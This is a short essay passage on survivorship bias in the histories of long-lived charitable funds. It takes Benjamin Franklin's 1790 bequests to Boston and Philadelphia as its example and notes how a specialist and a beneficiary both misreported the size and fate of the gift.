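Case histories of funds that survived can be misleading. If funds have a 2% risk of failing each year, fewer than two in a hundred last 200 years. If a hundred donors had copied Franklin in 1790, we might now be reading about the two whose money survived and crediting their foresight. None of these histories starts from a full list of the funds people set up, so we can't use them to work out what share lasted.

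Franklin's funds also had more defenders than a tanner's £1,000 gift to his town would have had, because Franklin was one of the most famous people in America. The Philadelphia judge who decided on the money in 1993 told DeLeon that it would be unfortunate if "its special nature was lost".

Even so, people lost track of the facts. Vierling reported in 1923 that Philadelphia had spent its bequest at once and never set up a trust, although the fund was still operating then. Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* quotes a Pennsylvania foundation that received some of the money and believed Franklin had left each city $2,000, less than half the true amount. Since a specialist and a beneficiary both got Franklin's gift wrong, the fate of an unknown donor's fund would be very hard to trace.
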